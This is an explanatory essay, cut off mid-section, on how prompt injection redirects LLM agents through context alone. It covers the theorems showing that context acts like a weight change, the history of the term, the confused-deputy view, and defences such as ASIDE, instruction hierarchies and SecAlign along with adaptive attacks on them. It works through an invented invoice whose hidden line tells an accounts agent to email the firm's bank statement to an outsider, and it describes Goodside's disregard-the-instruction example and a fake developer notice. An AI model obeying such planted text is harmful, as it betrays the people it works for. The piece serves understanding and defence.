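# How prompt injection and context manipulation change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights, and how this differs from jailbreaking

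## Weights, context and how an agent acts

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Can text alone redirect an AI agent built on that model, without changing the weights? In prompt injection, an agent obeys a stranger's text as if someone it works for had written it. In jailbreaking, someone gets a model to produce what its safety training or its provider's policy forbids. Are these the same thing?

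An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. A program gives the model text, the model responds with a request to use a tool such as a search engine or a mailbox, the program runs the tool and passes back the result, and the loop repeats until the task is done. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts this with a bare language model, which takes one input and produces one output. An agent keeps track of information over many turns and changes its surroundings through its tools. Its principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow, usually the user who sets the task and the developer who built the product.

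### Training and inference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one of them, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. In symbols, the model computes

P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ ; θ)

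where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far and θ stands for the weights. Even a small model today has billions of them.

Training sets θ. It usually starts with pre-training, as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains. An algorithm works through a huge body of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the two closer. This produces a base model, which will continue any text. Developers then often fine-tune the base model for chat by training it further on material formatted as a series of messages. This later stage also includes training the model in what to refuse.

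Running a trained model is called inference. During inference the weights θ stay fixed, and only the token sequence x₁ to xₙ changes from one request to the next. Two runs on identical tokens can still produce different outputs, because drawing each new token involves chance. A provider may also replace the model with a newer one, or train a later model on collected conversations, but the provider chooses to do that training separately from answering requests.

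The model therefore keeps nothing from a request once it has answered, so the software has to resend earlier exchanges if later answers are to take account of them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. Each request is stateless, meaning that it doesn't rely on a stored record of the conversation at the other end, so Codex sends the whole history every time, including old tool calls. The user sees a continuing conversation, but with each follow-up question the model receives a longer text while its weights stay the same.

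### One sequence of tokens

The context is everything the model receives at one step. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), it commonly includes system instructions, the user's queries, the dialogue so far, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. These enter the context in different ways, but the model receives them as one continuous stream of tokens.

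The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and normally comes near the start of the context. It is accompanied by descriptions of the available tools, which give each tool's name, what it does and what information a call must include. The user's request comes after these.

A retrieved page enters the sequence when a program searches the web or a document store and copies in the text it finds. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that agents that use the web therefore hold developer instructions and third-party content in a single natural-language context. Results from other tools, such as a calculator, a database or a mailbox, enter the same way. When an agent "opens" an email, the program fetches the email's text and adds it to what the model reads.

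In most agents, a stored memory is a note that the software saves in a file or database and copies back into the context when it seems relevant. The note can last for months after the conversation ends without changing the model's weights. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes one step of an agent with such a memory, in which the model processes the system prompt, retrieved memories, tool descriptions and current input together and uses them to generate either a tool call or a final answer.

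OpenAI's guide to the message format of its open gpt-oss models gives a complete example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. When the model is about to answer, its input is a single string containing the system text, the developer's instructions, the definitions of three tools, the user's question, a line of the model's earlier reasoning, its call to the weather tool and the result (sunny, 20 degrees). The string ends with a marker that opens the model's next message.

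The sequence must fit within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one inference call. Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could use up this window. To avoid this, Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter substitute, which in an early version was a summary the model wrote. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ChatGPT also shortens long conversations, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The software therefore determines what is in the context at any moment.

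### Role labels

Whether to act on a request often depends on who made it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a fund transfer, which is routine when a manager asks for it and potentially catastrophic when a stranger does. The manager's words and the stranger's may be only a few lines apart in the same sequence, so role labels mark which is which.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chat template, a set of formatting rules, turns a list of messages into tokens. The template puts a special token at the start and end of each message, with the name of the role right after the start token. Only the template can insert these special tokens. If a user or a web page includes the characters that spell one, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens, which have different numbers. A model can therefore identify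 the true source of every message if it relies on the special tokens and ignores imitations.

However, the labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and they affect the output only because training has shaped the weights to respond to them. One sign of this is how much the formats vary. Hugging Face compares two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, and the other puts a speaker's tag in front of each message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) shows that model families also use quite different token sequences for the same role.

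OpenAI's *Model Spec* names five roles. "System" is for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for those from the application's maker, "user" for the end user's input, "assistant" for the model's own output, and "tool" for whatever a program returns. In this scheme, what most people call the system prompt is usually a developer message. Models that reason before they answer also need a way to mark their reasoning. Some model families use a separate role for it, while gpt-oss puts it in its own channel under the assistant role.

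When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool messages have no authority by default, and neither does quoted or untrusted text inside any other message. The model should ignore instructions in either unless someone with authority has delegated some to that text, for example when a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a specific web page. OpenAI's documents differ slightly on the lowest roles. The gpt-oss guide ranks assistant text above tool text, while the *Model Spec* gives neither any authority.

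This describes how models ought to behave, and OpenAI says in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match it. The labels don't always show who wrote a piece of text, because the application sets them and they record the channel through which the text arrived. In the *Model Spec*, the user role is also a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model, and Codex uses it for a description of the folder it is working in. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for what agents read, lists tool results under both the user role and the tool role. Developers can even send OpenAI's models "assistant" messages that no model produced.

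### The agent loop, with an invoice

An invented accounts assistant at a small firm will serve as an example. Similar products exist. Microsoft's *FAQs Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts and supplier details, matches the supplier and drafts a purchase document. Microsoft says the agent follows instructions in its code that users do not see, and that it posts nothing without a person's explicit approval. The invented assistant has somewhat wider powers.

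Its developer is a software company, whose system prompt tells it to process supplier invoices, check each supplier against the firm's register and prepare payments for the bookkeeper to approve. It has tools for:

- opening the mailbox and reading attachments
- looking up a supplier
- fetching the firm's bank statements, so that it can check whether an invoice has already been paid
- preparing a payment
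- sending email, so that it can query a supplier about a mistake

The user is the firm's bookkeeper, who types one sentence asking it to process the day's invoices. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The program assembles the first context. It contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the bookkeeper's request and a stored memory, saved some weeks earlier, that she likes payments dated for a Friday. The program sends all this to the model. The model's output is a tool call to open the day's mail.
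2. The program runs the call and appends both the call and its result to the sequence. The result is an email from a stationery supplier with a PDF attached. The longer sequence goes back to the model, which now outputs a call to read the attachment.
3. The text of the invoice joins the context: a supplier's name, an invoice number, a total of £480, a bank account and the payment terms. The model outputs a call to look up the supplier.
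4. The register entry comes back. The firm has used this supplier before and the bank account matches. The model outputs a call to prepare a payment of £480, dated Friday.
5. The payment tool returns a confirmation that the payment is waiting for approval. This time the model's output contains no tool call, only a short message to the bookkeeper reporting what it has done, and the loop ends.

The invoice run calls the same model five times, with the same weights each time. Each prompt keeps everything from the previous one and adds new material at the end. Bolin describes the same pattern in Codex, where each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. Real tasks can take many more rounds. *Isolated but Exposed* puts the usual limit in agent frameworks at 5 to 20 tool calls per user query. In the simplest version of the loop, the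 program carries out whatever call the model outputs without checking which piece of text led to it.

By the last step the context holds text from several hands.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Role label |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The developer | System or developer |
| The request to process the day's invoices | The bookkeeper, who is the user | User |
| The note about Friday payments | The assistant's software, from an earlier request by the bookkeeper | Varies with the design |
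| The email and the invoice | A stranger: the supplier, or whoever sent the message | Tool |
| The entry in the supplier register | The firm's own staff | Tool |
| The payment confirmation | The payment software | Tool |
| The tool calls and the closing message | The model | Assistant |

The register entry and the invoice have the same label, although the firm's staff wrote the entry and anyone who knows the firm's email address could have sent the invoice. The assistant cannot do its job if it ignores what strangers write, because the bookkeeper wants it to take the supplier's name, the total and the account number from the invoice and act on them. She has not asked it to follow any instructions the invoice contains.

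Now suppose the invoice has another line, in small type under the payment terms, asking whoever processes it to also email the firm's latest bank statement to an outside address. The sender has no account on the firm's systems, has no access to the model and has never messaged the assistant. At step 3, the program copies this line into the context with the rest of the invoice.

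## How context changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed

The accounts assistant runs on the same weights whether or not the invoice contains the extra line about the bank statement, and only the token sequence differs. The assistant's behaviour depends on both the weights and the token sequence, so changing the tokens can be enough to change what it does.

### Behaviour as a set of probabilities

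A model's behaviour in a given situation is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible outputs:

P(output | context ; θ)

Since the model generates an output token by token, the probability of a whole output y₁, y₂, …, yₘ in context c is a product:

P(y₁ | c ; θ) × P(y₂ | c, y₁ ; θ) × … × P(yₘ | c, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁ ; θ)

The weights θ are the same in every factor, so any difference in these probabilities between two contexts comes from c. In an invented example, after an ordinary invoice the model gives a probability of 0.97 to looking up the supplier and 0.0001 to emailing a bank statement to an outside address. With the extra line in c, the same weights might give 0.80 and 0.15. Once the model has output the first few tokens of an email call, those tokens are in the context too, and they usually make the rest of the call more likely.

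Context has this much influence partly because the same words appear in training text with many different continuations. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives the example of someone saying they didn't enjoy a film. The next words might be more of the review, a negative sentiment label, or a French translation. A model that has learned all three patterns depends on the surrounding text to determine which one it produces.

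### In-context learning

People who use language models routinely rely on this through in-context learning, where a user puts a few worked examples before a new question and the model continues the pattern. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) formally defines the context as k pairs of inputs and answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), followed by a query. The model predicts the query's answer without any gradient-based optimisation, the step-by-step adjustment used in training. The bookkeeper might paste in three old invoices, each followed by the firm's own expense code, then a fourth without one. The model can often supply the right code, although it never saw this firm's scheme in training. If she leaves the examples out of her next request, the model has to guess the code again.

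Why would training on next-token prediction produce this ability? Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, offer a Bayesian answer. A model in training sees sequences from many different sources, which they call tasks, and nobody tells it which task it is looking at. The best possible predictor considers every task τ and weights each one by how probable the context so far makes it:

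P(next | context) = Σ P(next | context, τ) × P(τ | context), summed over all tasks τ

In their experiments, each training sequence consists of flips of a coin with a randomly chosen bias. If all biases are equally likely, the best estimate of the probability of heads, after h heads in n flips, is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Before any flips this gives 1/2. After ten flips with two heads, the same formula gives 3/12, or 1/4. A network trained on such sequences can learn to approximate this formula. It adapts to each coin through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading a sequence.

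Genewein and colleagues don't claim that their account covers everything large language models do. Nobody knows the full mix of tasks in the models' training data, and training is never perfect. As an idealisation, though, the account suggests how a line in an invoice could change an agent's behaviour so much, because the line is further evidence about what sort of text comes next.

### Context as a temporary change to a weight matrix

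Most current language models are transformers, which process tokens through a stack of blocks. The model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. In each block, a step called attention first adds information from earlier positions to that vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, starting by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights. The rest of the context affects a position only through attention.

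Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked whether one could delete the context and get the same output by altering that matrix instead. Let A be the attention output for a query token on its own, d the change in A that the context causes, and W the feed-forward network's first weight matrix. With the context present, the multiplication gives W(A + d). The task is to find a change ΔW such that

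(W + ΔW)A = W(A + d)

Subtracting WA from both sides leaves ΔW A = Wd. One solution is

ΔW = (Wd)Aᵀ / |A|²

where Aᵀ is A written as a row and |A|² is its squared length. Multiplying this by A gives (Wd)(AᵀA)/|A|², and since AᵀA equals |A|², the result is Wd, as required. So

W(A + d) = (W + (Wd)Aᵀ / |A|²) A

provided that A is not zero. The rest of the network receives the same vector either way, and its output is therefore the same.

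If W is the 2×2 identity matrix, A = (1, 0) and d = (0, 2), then W(A + d) = (1, 2) with the context. Since Wd = (0, 2) and |A|² = 1, ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the patched matrix W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Without the context, multiplying the patched matrix by A also gives (1, 2).

ΔW is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change that reproduces the context's effect, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It doesn't change the matrix's effect on any vector at right angles to A, so in the example the patched matrix still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1).

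Real blocks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Blocks with skip connections need a correction to a vector as well as to the matrix. Dherin and colleagues worked out that case and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear relationships from examples. The intermediate outputs of the two computations agreed to about one millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and to blocks with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most models use. It confirms the extended result on a five-layer transformer with the same kind of problem.

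As tokens arrive one by one, the sequence of patches can also be written as gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues concede that this is partly algebra, since any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Their experiment is better evidence. They gave a model some examples in context and separately fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same examples. The error on new questions fell similarly in both cases, and the implicit and actual weight changes pointed in similar directions. The experiment again used a small model on a simple regression problem, so the result may not carry over to language.

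### Tests on Gemma 3 and Falcon

The original theorem assumed a simpler block than the ones in most current models. Google's Gemma models, for example, have two input matrices in each feed-forward network and no bias terms, the added constants that absorbed part of the correction in the earlier proof. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to these newer blocks. In Gemma's case, a rank-one patch to each input matrix and a change to a vector that scales the network's output exactly reproduce the effect of the context, as long as certain intermediate values are not zero.

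For a whole model, the procedure works layer by layer. It first runs the model with the full context and records each block's output. It then runs the model without the context and patches the first block until its output matches the recording. This gives the second block the right input, so it can be patched the same way, and so on to the last block.

The researchers tested this on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Only the unmodified model received the prompt, so the patches to the other model had to reproduce the effect of both the prompt and the forecast so far. At each step, the researchers compared the two models' next-token probabilities. When the top choices differed, they made the patched model continue from the unmodified model's token.

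In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models chose the same token every time. In bfloat16, a common but less precise format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a numerically steadier version of the patch raised this to 100%. In a test on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the method also worked when the context included an image. With Falcon 7B, an open model of a different design, the outputs matched on every token even in bfloat16.

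These are a few short generations, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. They mainly show that rounding errors don't break the equivalence in real models.

### Does this make context a kind of weight change?

If every context is equivalent to some change in the weights, the claim that prompt injection doesn't change the weights might seem like a technicality. On this view, the person who emailed the invoice has in effect fine-tuned the model.

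However, the patch depends on A, which is different for each token. Suppose that a second token in the 2×2 example has an attention output of (1, 1) without the context, and that the same context changes this by (3, 0). The correct result is then (4, 1), but the patch computed for the first token gives (1, 3). This is why Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute new patches for each token of the forecast, and why Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed change to the weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a context.

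The model doesn't compute these patches either. Dherin and colleagues call them implicit because they belong to a different calculation that would give the same output but is never run. The hardware multiplies by W throughout. When the software drops the invoice from the context, d and the patch disappear, and the weights file is unchanged. Other customers' requests to the same model are unaffected. The planted line can have an effect next week only if something, such as a stored memory, puts it back into the context.

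Dherin and colleagues computed an approximate fixed patch for a single-layer transformer by finding the matrix that best fitted the separate patches for up to 100 sample queries. The patch became more accurate on new queries as they used more samples. Saving such a matrix into a model would change its weights in the ordinary sense, but that requires access to the stored model, which the sender of an invoice doesn't have.

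The theorem is also of limited use for explaining attacks, because it holds for any text, including the bookkeeper's own request, and even for a network with random, untrained weights. It shows that text can have the same effect as a certain kind of weight change, but not why a model follows one piece of text and ignores another. That depends on what training has put into W.

### What a prompt can bring out

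How far, then, can text push a model whose developers have trained it to behave well? Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions it can push the model all the way into bad behaviour. They give each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some trait, such as politeness, and measure a model by the average score of what it writes. The main theorem then has these premises:

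- The model's output distribution is a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, in which P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α, the share of the bad part, is greater than zero.
- P₋ has an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts are distinguishable. On text drawn from P₋, each further sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a log ratio that averages more than some fixed β.

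The argument resembles the coin example. If a prompt consists of sentences that P₋ would write, each sentence is evidence that the text comes from P₋, and the model shifts its predictions accordingly. After n such sentences, the odds on P₋ have typically grown from about α to at least α × e^(βn). They reach even odds when n is about log(1/α)/β. To bring the average score within ε of γ or lower, the theorem guarantees that there is a prompt with a length of

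(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences.

The result is worrying because the initial share α appears only inside a logarithm. In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 20 and β is 5, the bad part starts with a share of about two in a billion, yet four sentences are enough to make its share equal to that of the rest. With ε at 0.1, the full formula gives a little under five sentences.

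Some defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. With further assumptions about how similar P₋ and P₊ are, the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of a well-behaved system prompt placed first. In a conversation, the model's own refusals stay in the context and count as evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh. Generating n answers and keeping the best adds only a log n term inside the brackets.

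Wolf and colleagues also tried this on the 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, then prompted the unmodified model with a series of sentences the copy had written. The unmodified model's output distribution moved towards the copy's, and after roughly three sentences its own statements were largely disagreeable, close to what the fitted values of α and β predicted. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. In some responses, the model still tried to avoid the bad behaviour.

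So examples of misconduct in the context were enough to produce misconduct without any change to the weights. But the prompt and the measurement concerned the same trait, so the experiment leaves open whether a few bad examples on one narrow subject would also lead to bad answers on unrelated ones, which would be a more serious failure.

The theory's weakest point is its assumption that a model's distribution contains a bad part that stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part. Any distribution can be split into two parts mathematically, but the parts may not meet these conditions. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a bad part from a real model, so they used a fine-tuned copy instead, and they leave to future work the question of how well real models fit the assumption. The theorem would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely, so that α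 was zero, but they doubt that current methods do this. They also found signs that training on human ratings makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinguishable, with β about five times higher than in the untuned base model. By the formula, a higher β shortens the prompt an attacker needs.

### What a prompt cannot add

Wolf's theorem concerns behaviour that is already in the model. Petrov and colleagues studied whether a prompt can give a model abilities it lacks, and concluded that it mostly can't. They examined prefix-tuning, in which a developer keeps the weights fixed and optimises extra vectors placed before the input at every layer. Such a prefix can do everything a text prompt placed first can do, and more, so its limits also apply to that text prompt.

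Their central observation follows from the way attention works. The attention that a position pays to all the others always adds up to one. Suppose that it pays 0.6 to the word "total" and 0.4 to the word "date". A prefix that draws half of the attention to itself cuts these to 0.3 and 0.2, and the ratio is still three to two. If a is the share of attention that a one-vector prefix takes, t the original attention output and v a fixed vector that depends only on the prefix, the new output is

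(1 − a)t + av

The prefix can pull the output towards v, but it can't change how this layer compares the words. Fine-tuning can, because it alters the matrices that determine the attention. The limit on the prefix holds strictly only within one layer. The next layer receives changed inputs, so its attention can shift, though less freely than under fine-tuning.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers they had trained. One had learned to sort numbers in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while the best prefix they could train achieved 0%. Another had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without any signal indicating which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between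 90% and 98%.

Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a larger model with the same training reached 93% on sorting numbers in ascending order and then adding one to each, a combination it had not been trained on. It reached only 1% on replacing each number with the number of times it occurred. That task isn't especially hard, since a small adjustment to the weights of a four-layer model, with as many trainable values as the prefix, reached 92%.

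Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this holds for large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large language models, and that the change was greater when the prefix was longer relative to the input. The two findings may be compatible, because the algebra fixes only the ratios among the other tokens within a layer. Petrov and colleagues also note that specially constructed weights would let a prefix produce any function from one sequence to another. They leave open whether text after the content is more powerful than text before it, which matters here because an attacker's text usually arrives after the system prompt and the user's request.

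The Bayesian account implies a similar limit. According to Genewein and colleagues, a long enough prompt can in theory steer an ideal predictor to any single task that its training covered, but it may fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. They trained networks on coins of every bias and then tried to adapt them to a population in which half the coins came up heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. Tuning the weights could adapt the networks to this mixture, but no sequence of flips in the prompt can, because more flips only make the predictor surer of a single bias.

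The number of possible prompts also limits how many behaviours a prompt can select. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, a one-token prompt can take ten values, so it can select at most ten behaviours. But there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign a one-token answer to each of ten one-token questions. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader version for prompts made of ordinary tokens. For some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers, however we change a prompt of reasonable length. The paper also finds that very short prompts do little for long tasks, and that very long ones tend to outweigh the question, so the model gives the same answer to different questions.

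Yu and colleagues also show that finding the best prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But this result describes the hardest cases, and an attacker needs only a prompt that works. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that practical search methods often find one.

The limits on new abilities do little to protect the accounts assistant. Its developer gave it tools to fetch bank statements and send email, and the bookkeeper's ordinary work may involve both. The planted line only has to make a particular sequence of familiar tool calls more likely, which doesn't require teaching the model anything.

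## What prompt injection is and why models fall for it

The line in small type on the invoice is an attempted prompt injection. In a prompt injection, untrusted text enters the context alongside trusted instructions, and the model obeys it as if a principal had written it. This attack succeeds if the assistant emails the bank statement.

### Origin of the term

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside had asked the model to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to disregard the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 did so. It did the same when Goodside warned it in the request that the text might contain directions meant to trick it.

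Willison, a software developer, was mostly worried about products built on GPT-3. A developer could make a translation service by writing a fixed prompt and adding each customer's text to the end. GPT-3 received both as a single string, so a customer could write something that changed the task. Within days, strangers got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which replied to posts about remote work, to repeat nonsense words and disclose its own instructions.

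According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company had already noticed the flaw in classification tasks and privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022.

### Direct and indirect injection

In these early cases, the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attackers other than the user and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through material that the system retrieves.

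Suppose the software company adds a chat box to the accounts assistant, where suppliers can ask when they will be paid. A supplier types a fake developer notice into it, saying that payments no longer need the bookkeeper's approval. This is direct injection, because the attacker writes to the assistant directly. The invoice is a case of indirect injection, because its sender never opens a chat with the assistant. The bookkeeper starts the run in good faith, and the program fetches the sender's text for the model to read. The victims are the bookkeeper and her firm.

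Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to deliver planted text. An attacker can put it on a web page for a search to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail, or trick people into pasting it into a chat themselves. A short planted instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and models that accept images may read instructions hidden in a picture. In early 2023, the researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. Instructions on a web page affected Bing Chat even when they were invisible to a person viewing the page.

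They also use "prompt injection" for a user's attempts to get round a model's content restrictions, a usage that others dispute.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. An insecure program might build a supplier search by pasting the user's text into a command, between quotation marks. If the user types a closing quotation mark followed by a command to delete the supplier table, the database runs that command too.

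Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the name should go, and the program sends the name separately, so the database can only treat it as a value. If someone types a deletion command into the search box, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name.

Willison (2022) hoped language models could have a similar separation, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, and that injections in the data input still worked. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison also asked for formal research proving that such a separation could give solid protection. By April 2023, he thought the separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

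In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two has become dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

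The two systems also do different jobs. A developer can write a database query in advance and leave a gap for a name, but the accounts assistant's actions can't be written in advance because they depend on the invoice. A defence must therefore let the invoice affect the payment while blocking the request for a bank statement.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. In this kind of problem, a program has more access than the person it is serving, and that person gets it to use that access on their behalf.

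For example, an office's backup program can write to every folder because its job requires it. An employee who has no access to the payroll folder asks the program to save a backup there under the payroll file's name, and the program overwrites the payroll file. The employee did not have to break into anything, because the program used its own permissions on the employee's behalf.

Programmers can fix this by making the backup program check, before it writes to a folder, whether the employee who made the request has permission to write there. The fix works because the program can identify whose request it is handling.

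The accounts assistant is in a similar position, because it can fetch bank statements and the sender of the invoice cannot. When the model calls the email tool, the bookkeeper's sentence and the sender's small type may both have contributed, and nothing in the call identifies the text that led to it. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it, and that they should limit what a misled system can do.

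### The structural argument

David C bases this on how language models work, without an experiment of his own. The reasoning behind it has four steps.

1. A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens.
2. The role labels in that sequence are cues that the model has learned to respond to, and no separate mechanism enforces them.
3. A stranger's text can imitate the cues that mark a principal's words.
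4. A stranger's text can therefore borrow a principal's authority.

The argument shows that such borrowing is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens or rule out making it very rare. Researchers have tried to change each of the conditions that make it possible, with some success.

### Marking every data token

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The word "email" normally has the same embedding whether it comes from the bookkeeper or from the invoice, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding tokens. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this by rotating the embedding of every token that the software labels as data by 90 degrees. The software splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). If the embedding for "email" begins (0.3, 0.8), the model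 receives those numbers when the word is part of an instruction and (−0.8, 0.3) when it is part of a document.

The input is still one sequence, but each token now shows which kind of source it came from. Nothing the sender of an invoice writes can undo the rotation, because the software applies it according to where the text arrived.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on ordinary instruction-following examples. They trained unrotated versions on the same examples, using special tokens and a written explanation to mark the data. They measured separation by adding an unrelated instruction to a prompt. A model scores well if it follows this instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data part. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points and, for most models,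 changed the quality of ordinary answers little.

Rotation also made indirect injections less successful on average, but the benefit varied by benchmark and model. Zverev and colleagues measured attack success as the share of test prompts on which the output violated the real instruction. The average fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on text tasks from the BIPIA benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on a set of attacks from the StruQ benchmark. On the StruQ attacks, the rate fell from 45% to 8% for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45% to 50% for Llama 2 7B.

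In the rotated Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell data tokens from instruction tokens with 100% accuracy from the start of processing, yet 47% of the same StruQ attacks succeeded. So a model can have perfect information about which text is data and still follow instructions in it. The information does affect the model's behaviour, though. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text in a rotated model the embeddings used for instructions, the model followed it almost twice as often.

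They trained these models without any examples of attacks, so rotation might work better combined with training against injection. They also tested only single exchanges in which the data was already separated from the instructions. An agent's context is harder to divide, because a user may paste a stranger's email into a request.

### Training in an instruction hierarchy

A learned cue can still be reliable. Ye and colleagues recount that in 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to respect an explicit instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The training examples contain conflicts between text with different labels, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked text.

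Recent models resist simple injections. Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in 100 web pages and asked an agent with access to a secret file to summarise each page. Most of the OpenAI models they tried, including o4-mini and GPT-5, attempted to upload the file in 0% to 2% of cases. The exception was the small open model gpt-oss-20b, which attempted it in 26% of cases.

But a low attack success rate could have two causes. The model may ignore the command because it recognises that the text came from a web page. Ye and colleagues call this role perception, and it would work however the attack was worded. Or the model may have learned from past attacks that requests to upload secret files are suspicious, which they call attack memorisation. A model that relies on memorisation could fail when an attacker finds an unfamiliar approach.

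Several results point to memorisation or other shortcuts. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often did not change the output. In another, fine-tuning taught models to go by a text's position instead of its role. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that were revised in response to what each defence did (reported in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). The attack success rate against StruQ, which fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions in data, rose from 62% with fixed attacks to 100% with adaptive ones. Against SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer answers that ignore the injection, the rate rose from 5% to 96%.

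SecAlign did much better in a later test. In *CounterSteer*, a paper mainly about a different defence, Russinovich (2026) applied SecAlign to gpt-oss-20b and tried 24 wordings of an attack on each of 18 cases. The attack succeeded in only one case. However, SecAlign's training had covered the same families of wording, and the 2025 attackers searched more widely. Training can clearly make injection harder, but its effect on a new kind of attack is hard to predict from its success against familiar ones.

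### Role probes

The sender of an invoice usually cannot forge a role label, because only the chat template can insert the special tokens. But Willison (2024) passes on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that some tokenizers, the programs that turn text into tokens, convert the written form of a special token into the real one. Software that does this to untrusted text has a flaw much like SQL injection, and its developers can fix it in a similar way.

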